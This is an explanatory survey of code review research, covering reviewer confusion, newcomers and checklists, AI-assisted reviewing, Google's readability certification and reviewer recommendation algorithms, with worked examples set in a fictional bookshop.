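Two years later, Ebert, Castor and colleagues surveyed developers for *Confusion in Code Reviews* and compared the answers with 307 Android comments labelled as confused. They received only 54 valid responses, 17 from a first round sent to more than 4,600 email addresses and the rest through Facebook and Twitter. About 41% said they felt confused at least half the time when reviewing code, compared with 12% when having their own code reviewed. People who often feel confused may have been more willing to respond, so the 41% could be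 too high for developers in general. The researchers found no significant difference between more and less experienced reviewers, but with so few people they could have detected only a large one.

The most common reason for confusion was that nobody had explained why the change was needed (66 of 507 mentions across the survey and the comments). The next most common were questions about qualities such as readability and speed (49), unfamiliarity with the existing code (47), and lack of programming skill (40).

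For *An exploratory study on confusion in code reviews* (2021), Ebert, Castor and colleagues asked 62 developers how often each of 28 reasons confused them. The top group of reasons were long or complex changes, poorly organised work (such as an unclear description), changes that depend on one another, missing documentation and no explanation of why the change was made. Whoever wrote the change can do something about most of these. Unfamiliarity with the existing code was just behind, in the second group. It averaged 2.1, compared with 2.4 for long or complex changes, on a scale where 0 is "not at all", 2 is about once a month and 5 is "more than once a day".

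Lack of programming skill, one of the most mentioned reasons in the earlier study, came second to last. The researchers suspect that developers don't like to admit to lacking skill. If so, developers may also understate their unfamiliarity with the code.

In the earlier survey, developers most often said that confusion delayed the decision to merge (31 of 98 mentions). They also mentioned worse reviews, longer discussions and less confidence in their own judgment. One said confusion sometimes led to a better solution. To deal with confusion, they most often asked for information (36 of 116 mentions) or studied the existing code and its documentation (28). Others talked to colleagues outside the review tool or tried out the change.

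Some reviewers approved changes they did not understand. Ebert and colleagues counted eight mentions of this as an effect of confusion and one as a way of coping with it. One respondent described the practice as "Blindly approve the change and hope your coworker knows what they're doing", and called it clearly the worst outcome. Nine mentions show that it happens but not how often. Some respondents may have been too embarrassed to mention it, and stored reviews are little help in measuring it, because an approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer understood the code.

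### Professional programmers reviewing unfamiliar science

In the pilot that Petre and Wilson describe, the Mozilla developers had difficulty partly because they were unfamiliar with computational biology, but also because they couldn't contact the scientists and mostly couldn't run the code, which came with few comments, tests or sample data. Most of the reviewers didn't read the accompanying paper in detail, usually because they felt they lacked the expertise. One read the abstract, looked through the code and decided that the rest of the paper wouldn't help.

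The reviewers could still work out what the code did and whether it did so efficiently. They commented on algorithms, syntax and style, but not on the overall design. None felt able to judge whether the code implemented the science properly. But one noticed that the code he had received didn't perform the analysis the paper was about, which shows that an outsider can sometimes catch a basic mismatch.

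The code authors particularly valued advice on readability, reuse, speed and missing tests. Most were largely self-taught programmers, so advice that a professional developer would consider elementary may have been new to them. Their satisfaction is a poor measure of what the reviewers missed, because an author who is unaware of a scientific mistake can't tell that a reviewer missed it.

The pilot can't show how much of the reviewers' difficulty was due to not knowing biology. They might have done much better if they had been able to run the programs and talk to the authors. Nearly all of them missed the conversation that normally goes with a review, and one said it would have been easier if they could have contacted the scientist.

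### Where a reviewer can find the answers

The table covers the seven needs that Pascarella and colleagues identified and two more from the Mozilla pilot. The entries are inferences from the examples in these studies, because none of the researchers tested which sources of information were sufficient.

| What the reviewer needs to know | The change itself | Its description | A search of the repository | A person who knows the system |
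|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would another solution work? | Often, for a small rewrite | If it explains what the author rejected | If other code or tests show the constraints | The only source for unwritten constraints |
| Has the reviewer understood the change? | Partly | Yes, if it is accurate | Tests can help | The author can confirm |
| Why is the author making the change? | Rarely | Yes, if it gives the reason or links to a bug report | Sometimes | The only source if nobody wrote the reason down |
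| How does the surrounding code behave? | No | Rarely | Usually | Needed for undocumented outside systems |
| Is this code necessary? | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often, by finding duplicates and uses | Needed if something outside the repository uses it |
| How would a specialist solve this? | No | No | Past changes suggest whom to ask | Usually the only source |
| Should the author split the change? | Often | Often | Shows which parts depend on each other | Rarely needed |
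| Does the code run properly? | Only if the reviewer can run it | Can explain how to run it | Tests and sample data help | Rarely needed |
| Does the code follow the right rules for its field or business? | No | If it states the rules | If someone recorded them | Often the only source |

A careful generalist can meet most of these needs without an expert if the author writes a good description and the project has good tests, but this takes time. Someone who already knows the code can skip much of the searching, which is one reason Bacchelli and Bird advise including code owners when the aim is to find defects. They also warn that if the author is the only expert, no expert is left to review the change, so they recommend that teams spread knowledge of the code more widely.

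### A line that looks right

Suppose the bookshop wants to stop abandoned orders from tying up stock. Ruth writes a program that runs every night and includes these lines:

```python
if order.paid_at is None and order.age_in_days > 30:
    cancel(order)
```

Here `paid_at` is the time of payment, which stays empty until the customer pays. Ruth wrote in the description, "Cancel abandoned orders after 30 days so that the books go back on sale." Daniel, who has never worked on this part of the code, checks the lines against the description. They match, and the tests pass.

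But the shop lets schools pay by invoice within sixty days. The sales manager agreed this with the schools years ago, and nobody recorded it in the code. A school orders 200 books on 1 March and has until 30 April to pay. On 1 April the order is 31 days old, so Ruth's program cancels it and puts the books back on sale.

Daniel could not have seen the problem from the two lines, and the description was misleading because it treated every unpaid order as abandoned. A search for `paid_at` would have given him a clue. The website fills in the time when a card payment goes through, but office staff can also mark an order as paid by hand on another page. That page doesn't mention schools or sixty days, but it would have given Daniel a reason to ask when staff do this. Agnes, who used to deal with the school accounts, could have told him.

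If Daniel doesn't make that search, he will probably approve the change without feeling confused. In their 2021 article, Ebert and colleagues cite Armour's distinction between not knowing something and being unaware that you don't know it. Questions and expressions of confusion reveal only the gaps that reviewers have noticed, so research based on them can't show how often reviewers approve a change like Ruth's because they don't know that a rule exists. Knowing the system may help most with these unnoticed gaps, since Agnes would think of the schools as soon as she read the description.

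Once Agnes has explained the rule, Ruth can exclude invoiced orders and add a test that a school's 45-day-old unpaid order is not cancelled. The next reviewer can then find the rule by searching the repository. In Pascarella and colleagues' example about the false condition, the reviewer similarly suggested adding the author's explanation of when the condition could be false to the code, to prevent future mistakes.

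## What do newcomers contribute as reviewers, and how do they learn?

New hires at Microsoft wrote slightly less useful review comments than their colleagues, but caught up within about a year. How to help reviewers improve is less clear. In one experiment, checklists made little difference to how many defects inexperienced reviewers found. In another, an AI reviewer led experienced developers to report more problems, but no more of the serious ones.

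### New to programming, to the company or to the code

Suppose the bookshop hires Priya and Leo on the same day. Priya has programmed at a bank for fifteen years, while Leo has just finished a programming course. Both are newcomers, but only Leo is a novice. Priya could ask about an order total of zero on her first morning, though she wouldn't know about the schools that pay by invoice. Leo might miss both problems. If Agnes moves to the warehouse software after nine years at the shop, she will be a newcomer there.

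Bosu and colleagues measured how long a reviewer had worked at Microsoft. By that measure, Priya and Leo are equally inexperienced, and Agnes is a veteran anywhere in the company. The table shows the usefulness density of comments from new hires and from employees with more than a year at Microsoft.

| Project | New hires | After the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | 60% | 66% |
| Bing | 62% | 67% |
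| Office | 60% | 68% |
| Visual Studio | 60% | 70% |
| Exchange | 60% to 65%, with no steady trend | 60% to 65%, with no steady trend |

In the four projects with a trend, density was lowest in the first three months, rose most during the first three quarters and then stayed roughly level. Bosu and colleagues attribute the rise to new hires learning how Microsoft reviews code, how their project is designed and how their colleagues prefer code to be written. They conclude that after this period new hires can be as useful as senior reviewers. But they don't say whether they followed the same people over time. If weak reviewers were more likely to leave in their first year, density would rise with length of employment even if nobody improved.

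The gap of five to ten points is small beside the 33 points that separated first-time reviewers of a file from everyone else, and the two results are hard to reconcile. Someone who has just joined the company has reviewed almost nothing, so most of their comments should be on files that are new to them. First-time reviewers had a density of about 34.5% and other reviewers about 68%. If new hires did as well as anyone else in each situation, and a share *p* of their comments were on files they had never reviewed, a density of 60% would require

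34.5*p* + 68(1 − *p*) = 60,

so *p* is only about 24%. Perhaps new hires keep returning to the same few files, or colleagues send them simple changes. It is also possible that the file comparison exaggerates the effect of unfamiliarity. If both results are right, two months of reviewing `refunds.py` prepare someone to comment on it better than nine years elsewhere in the company.

The researchers recommend inviting newcomers to review alongside one or two experienced reviewers, because newcomers learn to write useful comments by reviewing. This adds little work for the author. If Leo joins Agnes in reviewing Ruth's change and writes five comments, 60% of them useful, Ruth gets three useful comments and has to deal with two others, although Agnes may already have made some of the same points. Replacing Agnes with Leo would be riskier.

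Overall density also rose over time in four of the five projects. The researchers suspect that reviewers were getting to know the projects and that teams were improving how they ran reviews, but their data can't separate the two explanations.

### How people start reviewing

A company can tell new developers to start by reviewing code, as many Microsoft teams do, but open-source contributors usually have to work out for themselves how to get started.

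Some projects review in public, so newcomers can easily follow other people's reviews before attempting one. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* describes projects that review changes by email. The author, who may be a core developer or a novice fixing a trivial bug, sends the change to the project's mailing list. Anyone interested can reply, and the replies also go to the list. However, nobody has to reply, and some changes get no review.

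Code review for Drupal, a system for building websites, has two stages. One or more other contributors review a change first, and then a core committer, one of the few people who can accept changes, makes a final check. Newcomers can take part in the first stage, knowing that a committer will look for mistakes after them. The DropTimes' *A Drupal core maintainer shares peer code review best practices*, which announced a 2023 talk, describes core committers as ideal mentors because they see both good and bad reviews by other people.

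Some evidence supports leaving the final check to experienced people. *Modern code review performance and human factors*, a briefing on 18 studies, cites a study of the Chromium browser in which files reviewed by experienced people had fewer vulnerabilities. That is a reason to include an experienced reviewer, but not to keep newcomers out of the first stage.

People also review code in modules they haven't written for, as the many review-only contributors in Qt and OpenStack show. But some of these reviewers may have written code for the module before the six months studied, or for other modules, so the figures don't show how soon after joining a project people begin to review.

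### Do checklists help inexperienced reviewers?

A checklist might help Leo if he doesn't know what to look for. *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 67 professional Java developers, aged 22 to 33, from an outsourcing company in India. Most were novice reviewers, though not novice programmers. About 72% did not regularly review code, and most had never used or worked on jEdit, the text editor whose code they reviewed.

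The researchers had published their plan in advance as *Do Explicit Review Strategies Improve Code Review Performance* (2020). They randomly assigned each developer to one of three groups:

- 29 developers reviewed the code however they liked.
- 23 had a checklist of 18 items, taken from checklists used at Microsoft. At least one item related to each defect in the code, without giving away where the defect was.
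- 15 had a guided checklist. It contained the same items, but the review tool went through the code one part at a time, highlighted the part to inspect and showed only the relevant items. Reviewers had to tick these before they could continue.

Everyone reviewed a small change and two large ones, looking only for functional defects. The table shows the average share of defects each group found.

| Change | Lines shown | Defects | No guidance | Checklist | Guided checklist |
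|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Large A | 490 | 9 | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Large B | 233 | 10 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |

On the small change, developers with the guided checklist found 0.6 of the three defects on average, while those without guidance found 0.2. The difference was statistically significant in a regression, but not when the researchers compared all three groups at once. On Large B, developers with the ordinary checklist found significantly more defects per hour than those without guidance. On Large A, both checklist groups found a smaller share of the defects than the group without guidance.

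These results are weak evidence for checklists. The regressions made sixteen comparisons between a checklist and no guidance, covering defects found and speed, on each change and overall. Only two of the sixteen differences were significant at the 5% level, and about one would be expected by chance. Across all three changes, the ordinary checklist raised the share of defects found by 2.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of almost six points. The guided checklist raised it by less than half a point, and people who used it spent a median of 53 minutes on the three reviews, compared with 42 for those without guidance.

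The experiment doesn't show that checklists are useless, because the developers found so few defects with or without one. On average they found little more than one of the 22 defects, and on each change more than half of them found none. Inexperience may not be the only reason, since before the experiment 39 of the 67 had worked for more than eight hours that day, and 30 said they were moderately or very stressed. Their employer had also assigned them to take part. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether giving reviewers an explicit strategy helps.

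Many participants didn't understand the changes well. They answered an average of 1.2 of 2 multiple-choice questions correctly on the small change, 1.5 of 4 on Large A and 1.4 of 3 on Large B, and they probably guessed some of those answers. A checklist can't make up for this. An item about guarding every division against zero may help Leo find the problem in Ruth's postage refund, but no general checklist will include a question about whether schools have sixty days to pay.

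The researchers expected checklists to work by reducing cognitive load, the demand a task places on working memory. The ordinary checklist did make Large B feel less demanding (4.7 compared with 5.3 on a seven-point scale), but participants who reported a higher load tended to perform better. The researchers suggest that novice reviewers may need to put in more mental effort to do well. If so, making a review feel easier is the wrong aim.

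Another approach is to have learners write the checklist themselves. *Assessing the Students' Understanding and their Mistakes in Code Review Checklists* (2021) describes an assignment in which students with limited programming experience wrote a checklist from a description of what the software should do. The assignment was meant to train them to anticipate defects before they saw any code. Such a checklist could cover rules that a general one leaves out. If the description of the bookshop's software mentioned the schools, Leo might write, "Does the program leave invoiced orders alone?" The researchers examined whether the students' questions could help identify defects and what mistakes the students made in writing them. Even with a good question, a student still has to find the answer in the code.

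Davila and Nunes excluded studies of teaching from their literature review, so its conclusions say little about how to train people like Leo.

### What experienced reviewers want to improve

Finding a defect is of little use if the reviewer can't explain it. In *Competencies for Code Review*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Calikli and colleagues (2023) identified 27 skills that reviewers need and had experts check the list. They then asked 105 reviewers how often they used each skill, how important it was, how good they were at it and how much they wanted to improve.

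The reviewers considered technical skills essential and were generally confident in their own. They considered clear communication and constructive feedback just as essential, but were less confident in their ability to provide them. The researchers recommend giving communication more attention in teaching. This fits the OpenDev developers' wish for appropriate language.

The advice may suit Priya better than Leo. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues invited developers with experience as reviewers to take their survey, so the respondents had already learned to review. Someone like Leo may lack the technical skills that they take for granted. The survey also measured confidence rather than performance, and reviewers who miss a defect usually don't find out.

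### Does an AI reviewer help someone who is new to the code?

An AI reviewer could point out problems that a newcomer would miss. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how such help affects professional developers. The 29 participants had at least three years of programming experience, with an average of 11, and all but three people had taken part in code review before. They were closer to Priya than to Leo, because the programs they reviewed were new to them but small and easy to understand.

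The researchers planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to faulty logic, in twelve short programs. They compared three kinds of review, with 24 reviews of each kind. In the first, the developer worked alone. In the second, the developer started from a review written by the language model GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the third, the developer started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written that review and had GPT-4 reword it, but they told participants that a program had produced it.

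Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported an average of 11.8 problems, compared with 7.7 for those working alone. But they found a median of 50% of the planted problems with or without it. Two outside developers rated the severity of the problems from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, other problems that developers found alone averaged 1.8, and other problems that GPT-4 found averaged 1.6. Starting from GPT-4's review didn't save time or make the reviewers more confident. It also gave the code's author more to read, because the average review grew from 16 sentences to 28.

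GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers who were given them added few more. These developers looked mostly where GPT-4 had commented. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working without its reviews. If a developer who finds half of the problems and a program that finds 42% worked independently, they would together find about 71% (1 − 0.5 × 0.58). The real figure would be lower, because both would tend to find the easy problems, but it could still be well above 50%. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the human reviewer has finished.

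GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones would probably catch more of the planted problems. Developers might then get results like those of the developers who were given reviews pointing out every problem. That group included nearly all of these problems in their final reviews, but took about as long as developers working alone because they still had to check each comment against the code.

It is uncertain how this would apply to novices, because every participant in the study had at least three years of experience. Among them, years of experience made no detectable difference to whether they found a planted problem. Leo might gain more from the help than Priya, since he would miss more on his own, but he might also be worse at rejecting bad advice. Even these experienced developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 reported.

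A better review also doesn't mean the reviewer has learned anything. If an AI reviewer has already commented on the zero total when Leo opens Ruth's change, he can agree without looking for the fault himself. He may remember the point next time, or he may rely on the program to raise it. Tufano and colleagues didn't study how AI review affects the way developers pass knowledge to one another, but they mention it as an open question.

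A company could test this by showing some new hires the AI's comments from the start and others only after they had submitted their own. Both groups would later review the same unfamiliar code without help, and researchers would count the planted defects each group found. If new hires elsewhere learn as slowly as those at Microsoft, the practice period would need to last most of a year.

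## What does Google's readability certification add?

Readability is Google's certification that a developer can judge whether code follows the company's standards for a particular programming language. A certified reviewer can spot misused language features and broken conventions in files she has never seen. The code's owners judge whether a change suits the system it belongs to. Google studied the certification process and concluded that it was worthwhile, but its published account includes no figures.

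### One change, three approvals

*Software Engineering at Google*, a 2020 book by Google engineers, describes three approvals that a change needs before it goes into the shared code.

| Approval | What the approver judges | Who can give it |
|---|---|---|
| LGTM ("looks good to me") | Whether the code does what the author claims and other people can understand it | Any engineer except the author |
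| Owner | Whether the change is right for this part of the code | An owner of the directory, who may be the author |
| Readability | Whether the code follows the company's practices for the language | Anyone certified in that language, including the author |

Suppose the bookshop adopts these rules. Ruth, who is neither an owner nor certified, submits her postage refund code for review. Daniel asks about a zero total, Ruth adds a check, and he gives his LGTM.

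Priya has a Python certification but has never opened `refunds.py`. She objects to the default list `items=[]`, which Python would share between customers, and to the misleading name `amount`. Agnes, who owns the refund code, notices that Ruth's formula ignores the discount. Priya could make the same two comments on the warehouse software, but Agnes's knowledge of discounts would not help there.

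Most changes at Google need fewer people. If Agnes is also certified in Python, she can give all three approvals for Ruth's change. If she writes the change herself, she needs only an LGTM from one other engineer. In *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues analysed about nine million changes from January 2014 to July 2016. Fewer than a quarter had more than one approver besides the author.

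The rules therefore don't guarantee that a second expert reads the code. When Agnes is the author, Daniel may be the only reviewer, and he doesn't need a Python certification or any experience with refunds. If Agnes forgets about the discount, her change can still get all three approvals without anyone else knowing that the discount matters.

When different people give the approvals, the author usually gets the LGTM first and then goes to the owner or the certified reviewer. The owner can then focus less on individual lines and consider whether the code will be hard to maintain, or whether the team has the expertise to maintain it.

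Ownership is only a rough guide to file familiarity. Owners approve changes to whole directories, and each team decides how widely to share that permission, so an owner may never have changed or reviewed a particular file. Chromium's public rules require a review from an owner of each directory that a change touches. They separately advise authors to choose reviewers who know the area, and to check who last edited the file if they are unsure.

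### How developers earn the certification

Readability began in Google's early days, when Craig Silverstein, the company's third employee, sat down with every new hire and went through their first major change line by line. According to Google's *Knowledge Sharing*, another chapter of the book, volunteers joined in when the company began hiring faster than he could review.

A developer who wants the certification sends changes from ordinary work to a central group of readability reviewers. The reviewers look at how the developer uses the language, structures the code, designs APIs, chooses common libraries, documents the code and tests it. Greiler, in *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast*, adds that they even point out indentation and extra spaces. They are expected to cite the guideline behind each comment. As the developer learns the guidelines, the reviewers make fewer comments,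 and the developer eventually receives the certification. Each certification covers one language, so someone certified in Java has to go through the process again for Python.

*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a typical comment. The reviewer suggested a simpler way to test an error message in Python, which didn't require knowing what the program was for, and linked to the relevant advice. The code's author replied, "Done. Good idea!"

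Readability reviewers generally can't know much about the systems whose code they read. Modern Descartes' *Readability* (2023), an essay by a former reviewer, describes reviewing roughly 100,000 lines of Python by hundreds of authors. Even with only two hundred authors, that averages 500 lines each, far too few to learn how all their programs work.

The reviewers are volunteers who already have the certification, and they make up 1% to 2% of Google's engineers. When the book came out, about 20% of engineers were taking part at any one time, either as reviewers or as developers working towards certification.

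The book gives no typical duration for certification, but these percentages allow a rough estimate. Excluding reviewers, about 18% of engineers were working towards certification at any moment. If engineers stayed for an average of five years (an assumption) and each earned one certification, it would take about eleven months (18% of sixty months) of calendar time, during which they would also do their normal work. If some engineers never seek certification, it would take the others longer, and if many earn two, each would take less time.

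Teams without a certified member can face delays. HackerOne's *Getting the Certification to Review Code at Google* is a first-hand account from one such team, which had to ask other teams to approve all its JavaScript. This delayed its changes until the author and the team's technical lead decided to seek certification.

### Google's study of its own process

After automatic formatters became common, some engineers began to see readability as a hazing ritual. Jaspan says in *Measuring Engineering Productivity*, a third chapter of the book, that the teams in charge of C++ and Java at Google asked researchers whether the process was still worth the time. The teams promised to abolish it if its drawbacks outweighed its benefits or the benefits were negligible. Human readability reviews were most likely to be redundant for these two languages because they had the best automatic tools.

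The researchers surveyed developers who had just earned the certification, added questions from a quarterly survey of engineers, and analysed logs from Google's programming tools. The table shows what the book reports about some of their measures.

| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do certified authors get changes through faster? | Median times to review and submit a change | Yes, by a statistically significant amount |
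| Do they write better code? | Satisfaction with the quality of their own code | Higher than among uncertified engineers |
| Do developers learn from the process? | What they say they learned | They reported learning and changing their habits |
| Is the process worthwhile? | Opinions of those who completed it | A "significant majority" said yes |
| Are the reviewers inconsistent? | Share reporting inconsistent comments or criteria | Not reported |
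| Is the process slow or frustrating? | Share calling it uncertain, unclear, slow or frustrating | Not reported, but engineers named "pain points" |

The language teams kept the process but improved its tools and made it faster and more transparent. The book acknowledges complaints about bureaucracy and extra rounds of review but does not report how common they were.

The surveys probably make the process look better than it is. Developers who gave up on certification never received the survey about it, and those who had just succeeded may have answered more favorably because they were pleased. Jaspan acknowledges both problems.

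The logs don't depend on anyone's opinion, and the researchers adjusted for time at Google and for the extra reviewing that uncertified authors need. But certified authors may know their own projects better, which time at the company measures only partly. Their colleagues may also trust them more and read their changes less carefully, in which case faster approval wouldn't be a sign of better code. The researchers considered every available measure of code quality too poor to use, so the study can't show whether certification prevents faults.

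Sadowski and colleagues found that developers in their first year at Google typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. They suggest that reviewers have fewer questions as they become familiar with the code. Certification could also explain part of the difference, because developers who earn it no longer receive the strict readability reviews. They would then get fewer comments even if their code stayed the same.

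Jaspan and Green (2024), in *Measuring Developer Productivity*, say the study was meant to inform a decision about changing or eliminating readability. Outsiders can't check how large the time savings were, how many people answered the surveys or how many complained. Jaspan and Green's slides link to the data on review times, but the data is in a dashboard on Google's internal network.

Even the full data might not settle whether Google should require readability approval, because the study compared certified and uncertified authors who all worked under the same rule. Google could test the rule directly by exempting randomly chosen teams and following their code for several years. The study's measures also concern mainly authors, and none compares how useful certified and uncertified reviewers' comments are on unfamiliar files. The case for using certified reviewers on those files therefore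 rests on the kind of knowledge they have, not on measured results.

### Automating the language check

If certified reviewers can judge code without knowing the system, a program may be able to do some of their work. Vijayvergiya and colleagues describe AutoCommenter, a language model built at Google to do this. Google trained it partly on about 800,000 examples from past reviews in which a person had linked to a guideline. It reads one file of C++, Java, Python or Go, predicts which guidelines the code breaks and where, and posts a short explanation with a link. Google wanted to give authors faster feedback and let human reviewers concentrate on what the code does.

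About 3,000 volunteers began using AutoCommenter in July 2022. Several months later, only 54% of the comments that developers rated were rated positively. Fifteen developers from other teams then judged about 370 of the rated comments. Some were correct but not worth acting on, such as a request for a missing full stop. Google suppressed 22 of the guidelines that produced poor comments and rewrote the explanations for others, which was enough to reach its 80% target.

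That figure covers only comments developers chose to rate, about one in ten of the comments in the review tool. The researchers compared versions of the code and estimated that developers fixed the problem in about 40% of cases.

In July 2023, Google turned AutoCommenter on for a randomly chosen half of its developers. The researchers found no significant change in how long reviews lasted, how much time developers spent on them or how many rounds they took. Developers with the tool wrote code slightly faster, perhaps because they had to look up fewer guidelines. Google gave the tool to everyone that October.

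AutoCommenter also covers the guidelines unevenly. The guidelines it has cited at least once account for 68% of past human comments that linked to a guideline, but this doesn't mean it finds 68% of violations. About 90% of its comments cite the same 85 guidelines, which account for only 35% of those human comments. Still, the researchers judged that a conventional checker with fixed rules couldn't detect violations of 33 of the 50 guidelines AutoCommenter cited most often.

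Some of AutoCommenter's mistakes show that whether a language guideline applies can depend on the system. One guideline discourages flags (settings a user can change when starting a program) in library code, which many programs share. But some Google libraries use flags by design, and reviewers don't enforce the guideline in some older code. AutoCommenter had not learned these exceptions, so it sometimes posted comments discouraging new flags in existing libraries. A certified reviewer from another team could make the same mistake.

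Both human reviewers and automated tools have to keep up with changing guidelines. Google revised its advice on Python imports in early 2022, but AutoCommenter had been trained on older comments and kept giving the old advice until the researchers filtered it out.

The 2022 model could read only about 200 lines at a time. Newer models can read far more, which should help with exceptions that are visible elsewhere in the code, but not with rules that nobody has written down, such as the bookshop's sixty-day payment terms for schools.

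Google now uses AI to write much of its new code. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that the share was 25% in 2024. Willison (2026) quotes a statement made on Google's behalf that more than 40,000 of its software engineers use coding agents every week. Google has also added automated reviews to Conductor, an extension for its public coding tool Gemini CLI. According to InfoQ's *Google Launches Automated Review Feature in Gemini CLI Conductor* (2026), the reviews check AI-written code for quality and compliance with guidelines.

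This evidence doesn't show whether Google still requires someone certified in the relevant programming language to approve every change. Vijayvergiya and colleagues described readability as current practice in 2024, but Google may have changed it since. The rule in the 2020 book would suit agent-written code poorly, because a change by a certified author automatically has readability approval. If a certified engineer submitted an agent's code as her own, it would have that approval even if she hadn't read every line.

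## How do recommendation systems choose a reviewer?

A reviewer recommender is a program that compares a proposed change with a project's records, scores potential reviewers and lists those with the highest scores. Most recommenders treat past work as a sign of expertise, but they differ in how closely that work must relate to the files in the change. Some also try to spread reviews among more people, so that the team can still maintain a file if one person leaves. *Automating Code Review* (Tufano and Bavota, 2025) cites 36 studies on recommending reviewers.

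Finding a reviewer can be a problem in large open-source projects. Thongtanunam, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2015), in *Who should review my code?*, read the discussions of 1,461 changes from four projects. People discussed who should do the review in 4% of the LibreOffice sample and 30% of the Qt sample. The median time to a decision on changes with such a discussion ranged from 6 to 18 days, depending on the project, compared with less than a day for the others. The search for a reviewer may not have caused the whole delay, though, because someone is more likely to ask who should review a change if nobody has looked at it for a week.

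### From the same lines to similar paths

Balachandran's ReviewBot, built at VMware in 2013, looks for people who have changed or reviewed the same lines of code. But in the four projects that Thongtanunam and colleagues studied, developers had changed 70% to 90% of lines only once, so ReviewBot has very little history to use for most lines.

cHRev, which Zanjani, Kagdi and Bird (2016), in *Automatically recommending peer reviewers in modern code review*, introduced, uses comments on the whole file. It gives each person a score for each file:

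score = *c*/*C* + *w*/*W* + *t*

*c* is the number of review comments the person has written on the file, and *C* is the total number written by everyone. *w* is the number of days on which the person commented, and *W* is the number of days on which anyone did. The last term, *t*, is 1 if the person commented on the most recent of those days. Otherwise it is 1 divided by the number of days between the person's last comment and the file's latest one.

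Each term is at most 1, so the highest possible score is 3. Counting days as well as comments gives some credit to people who come back to a file repeatedly. But cHRev's score doesn't depend on what the comments were about, so someone who asked ten questions because they couldn't follow the code gets as much credit as someone who found ten faults.

RevFinder, the recommender that Thongtanunam and colleagues built, also counts reviews of other files with similar paths. A path is a file's location, such as `shop/checkout/vouchers.py`, which has three parts separated by slashes. The researchers assumed that files in similar places do similar jobs and that the same people understand them. RevFinder calculates the similarity of two paths, *f* and *g*, as

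similarity(*f*, *g*) = number of matching parts / number of parts in the longer path

RevFinder counts the matching parts of file paths in four ways: from the beginning, from the end, along the longest unbroken run they share, and along the longest sequence they share in the same order, even with other parts in between. Counting from the end can identify a file that someone has moved to another directory without renaming it.

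The program then ranks the reviewers in four steps:

1. It compares every file in the new change with every file in a past change and averages the similarities.
2. It gives that average to everyone who reviewed the past change.
3. It repeats this for all past changes and adds up each person's scores, which produces one ranked list for each way of counting.
4. It combines the four lists with a Borda count, a voting method. If a list has *M* candidates, each one gets *M* minus their rank in points, and the person with the most points overall comes first.

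The averaging can make RevFinder undervalue an exact match. Suppose a new change touches two files whose paths have nothing in common. A past change to the same two files scores only 0.5, because two of the four comparisons are between unrelated files. A past change to just one of them also scores 0.5.

RevFinder also gives old reviews as much weight as recent ones. A person who reviewed the checkout code for years can stay at the top of the list long after moving to other work.

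### One change, two rankings

Suppose Ruth changes `shop/checkout/vouchers.py`, which handles gift vouchers, and three colleagues could review it. Each of their past reviews covered a single file.

- Daniel has reviewed `vouchers.py` once, three other files in `shop/checkout` once each, and `tests/checkout/vouchers.py` once.
- Agnes has reviewed `vouchers.py` twice and nothing else nearby.
- Priya has reviewed `vouchers.py` once and nothing else nearby.

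A past review of `vouchers.py` itself has a similarity of 1 whichever way RevFinder counts shared path parts. Each of Daniel's three neighbouring files shares two of three parts with `vouchers.py` and scores 0.67, except when RevFinder counts from the end, because the file names differ. The test file also scores 0.67, except when RevFinder counts from the beginning.

| Way of counting | Daniel | Agnes | Priya |
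|---|---|---|---|
| From the beginning | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| From the end | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Longest unbroken run | 3.67 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Longest sequence in order | 3.67 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Borda points | 7 | 5 | 0 |

With three candidates, first place in a list is worth two points and second place is worth one. Daniel comes first in three of the four lists and second in the other, so RevFinder recommends him, followed by Agnes and then Priya.

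cHRev ignores the neighbouring files. Suppose the three colleagues have written ten comments on `vouchers.py`, on five different days, and nobody else has commented. Priya wrote the latest one.

| Part of the score | Daniel | Agnes | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comments | 1/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Share of days | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Days before the latest comment | 250 | 100 | 0 |
| Recency, *t* | 0.004 | 0.01 | 1 |
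| Total | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.80 |

cHRev puts Priya first, Agnes second and Daniel last, which is the reverse of RevFinder's order. Priya's lead comes entirely from the recency term. Without it, Agnes would be ahead by 0.90 to 0.80. The term also falls very fast, so even someone whose last comment came only ten days before Priya's would get about 0.1. That seems too harsh, since few people forget a file in ten days.

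Both rankings are plausible. Daniel probably knows most about how vouchers fit into the rest of the checkout, while Priya has the freshest memory of this file. The Microsoft results favour reviewers who have seen the file before, but all three reviewers have, so those results don't help much in choosing between them.

### Looking beyond the files

A change's description can also help identify a reviewer. TIE, the recommender in *Who should review this change*, compares file paths, as RevFinder does, and also models the words in review requests. If Daniel has often reviewed changes described with words like "voucher" and "discount", TIE can suggest him for a request with similar wording even if the files are in another part of the project.

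*CORRECT* (Rahman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) looks instead for experience with the libraries and specialised technologies the code uses. The team built it for Vendasta, a software company whose developers reuse their own libraries across many projects. CORRECT scores how similar the libraries and technologies in the changed files are to those in each of the project's 30 most recent closed pull requests. It gives each score to the people who reviewed that pull request, then suggests the five people with the highest totals.

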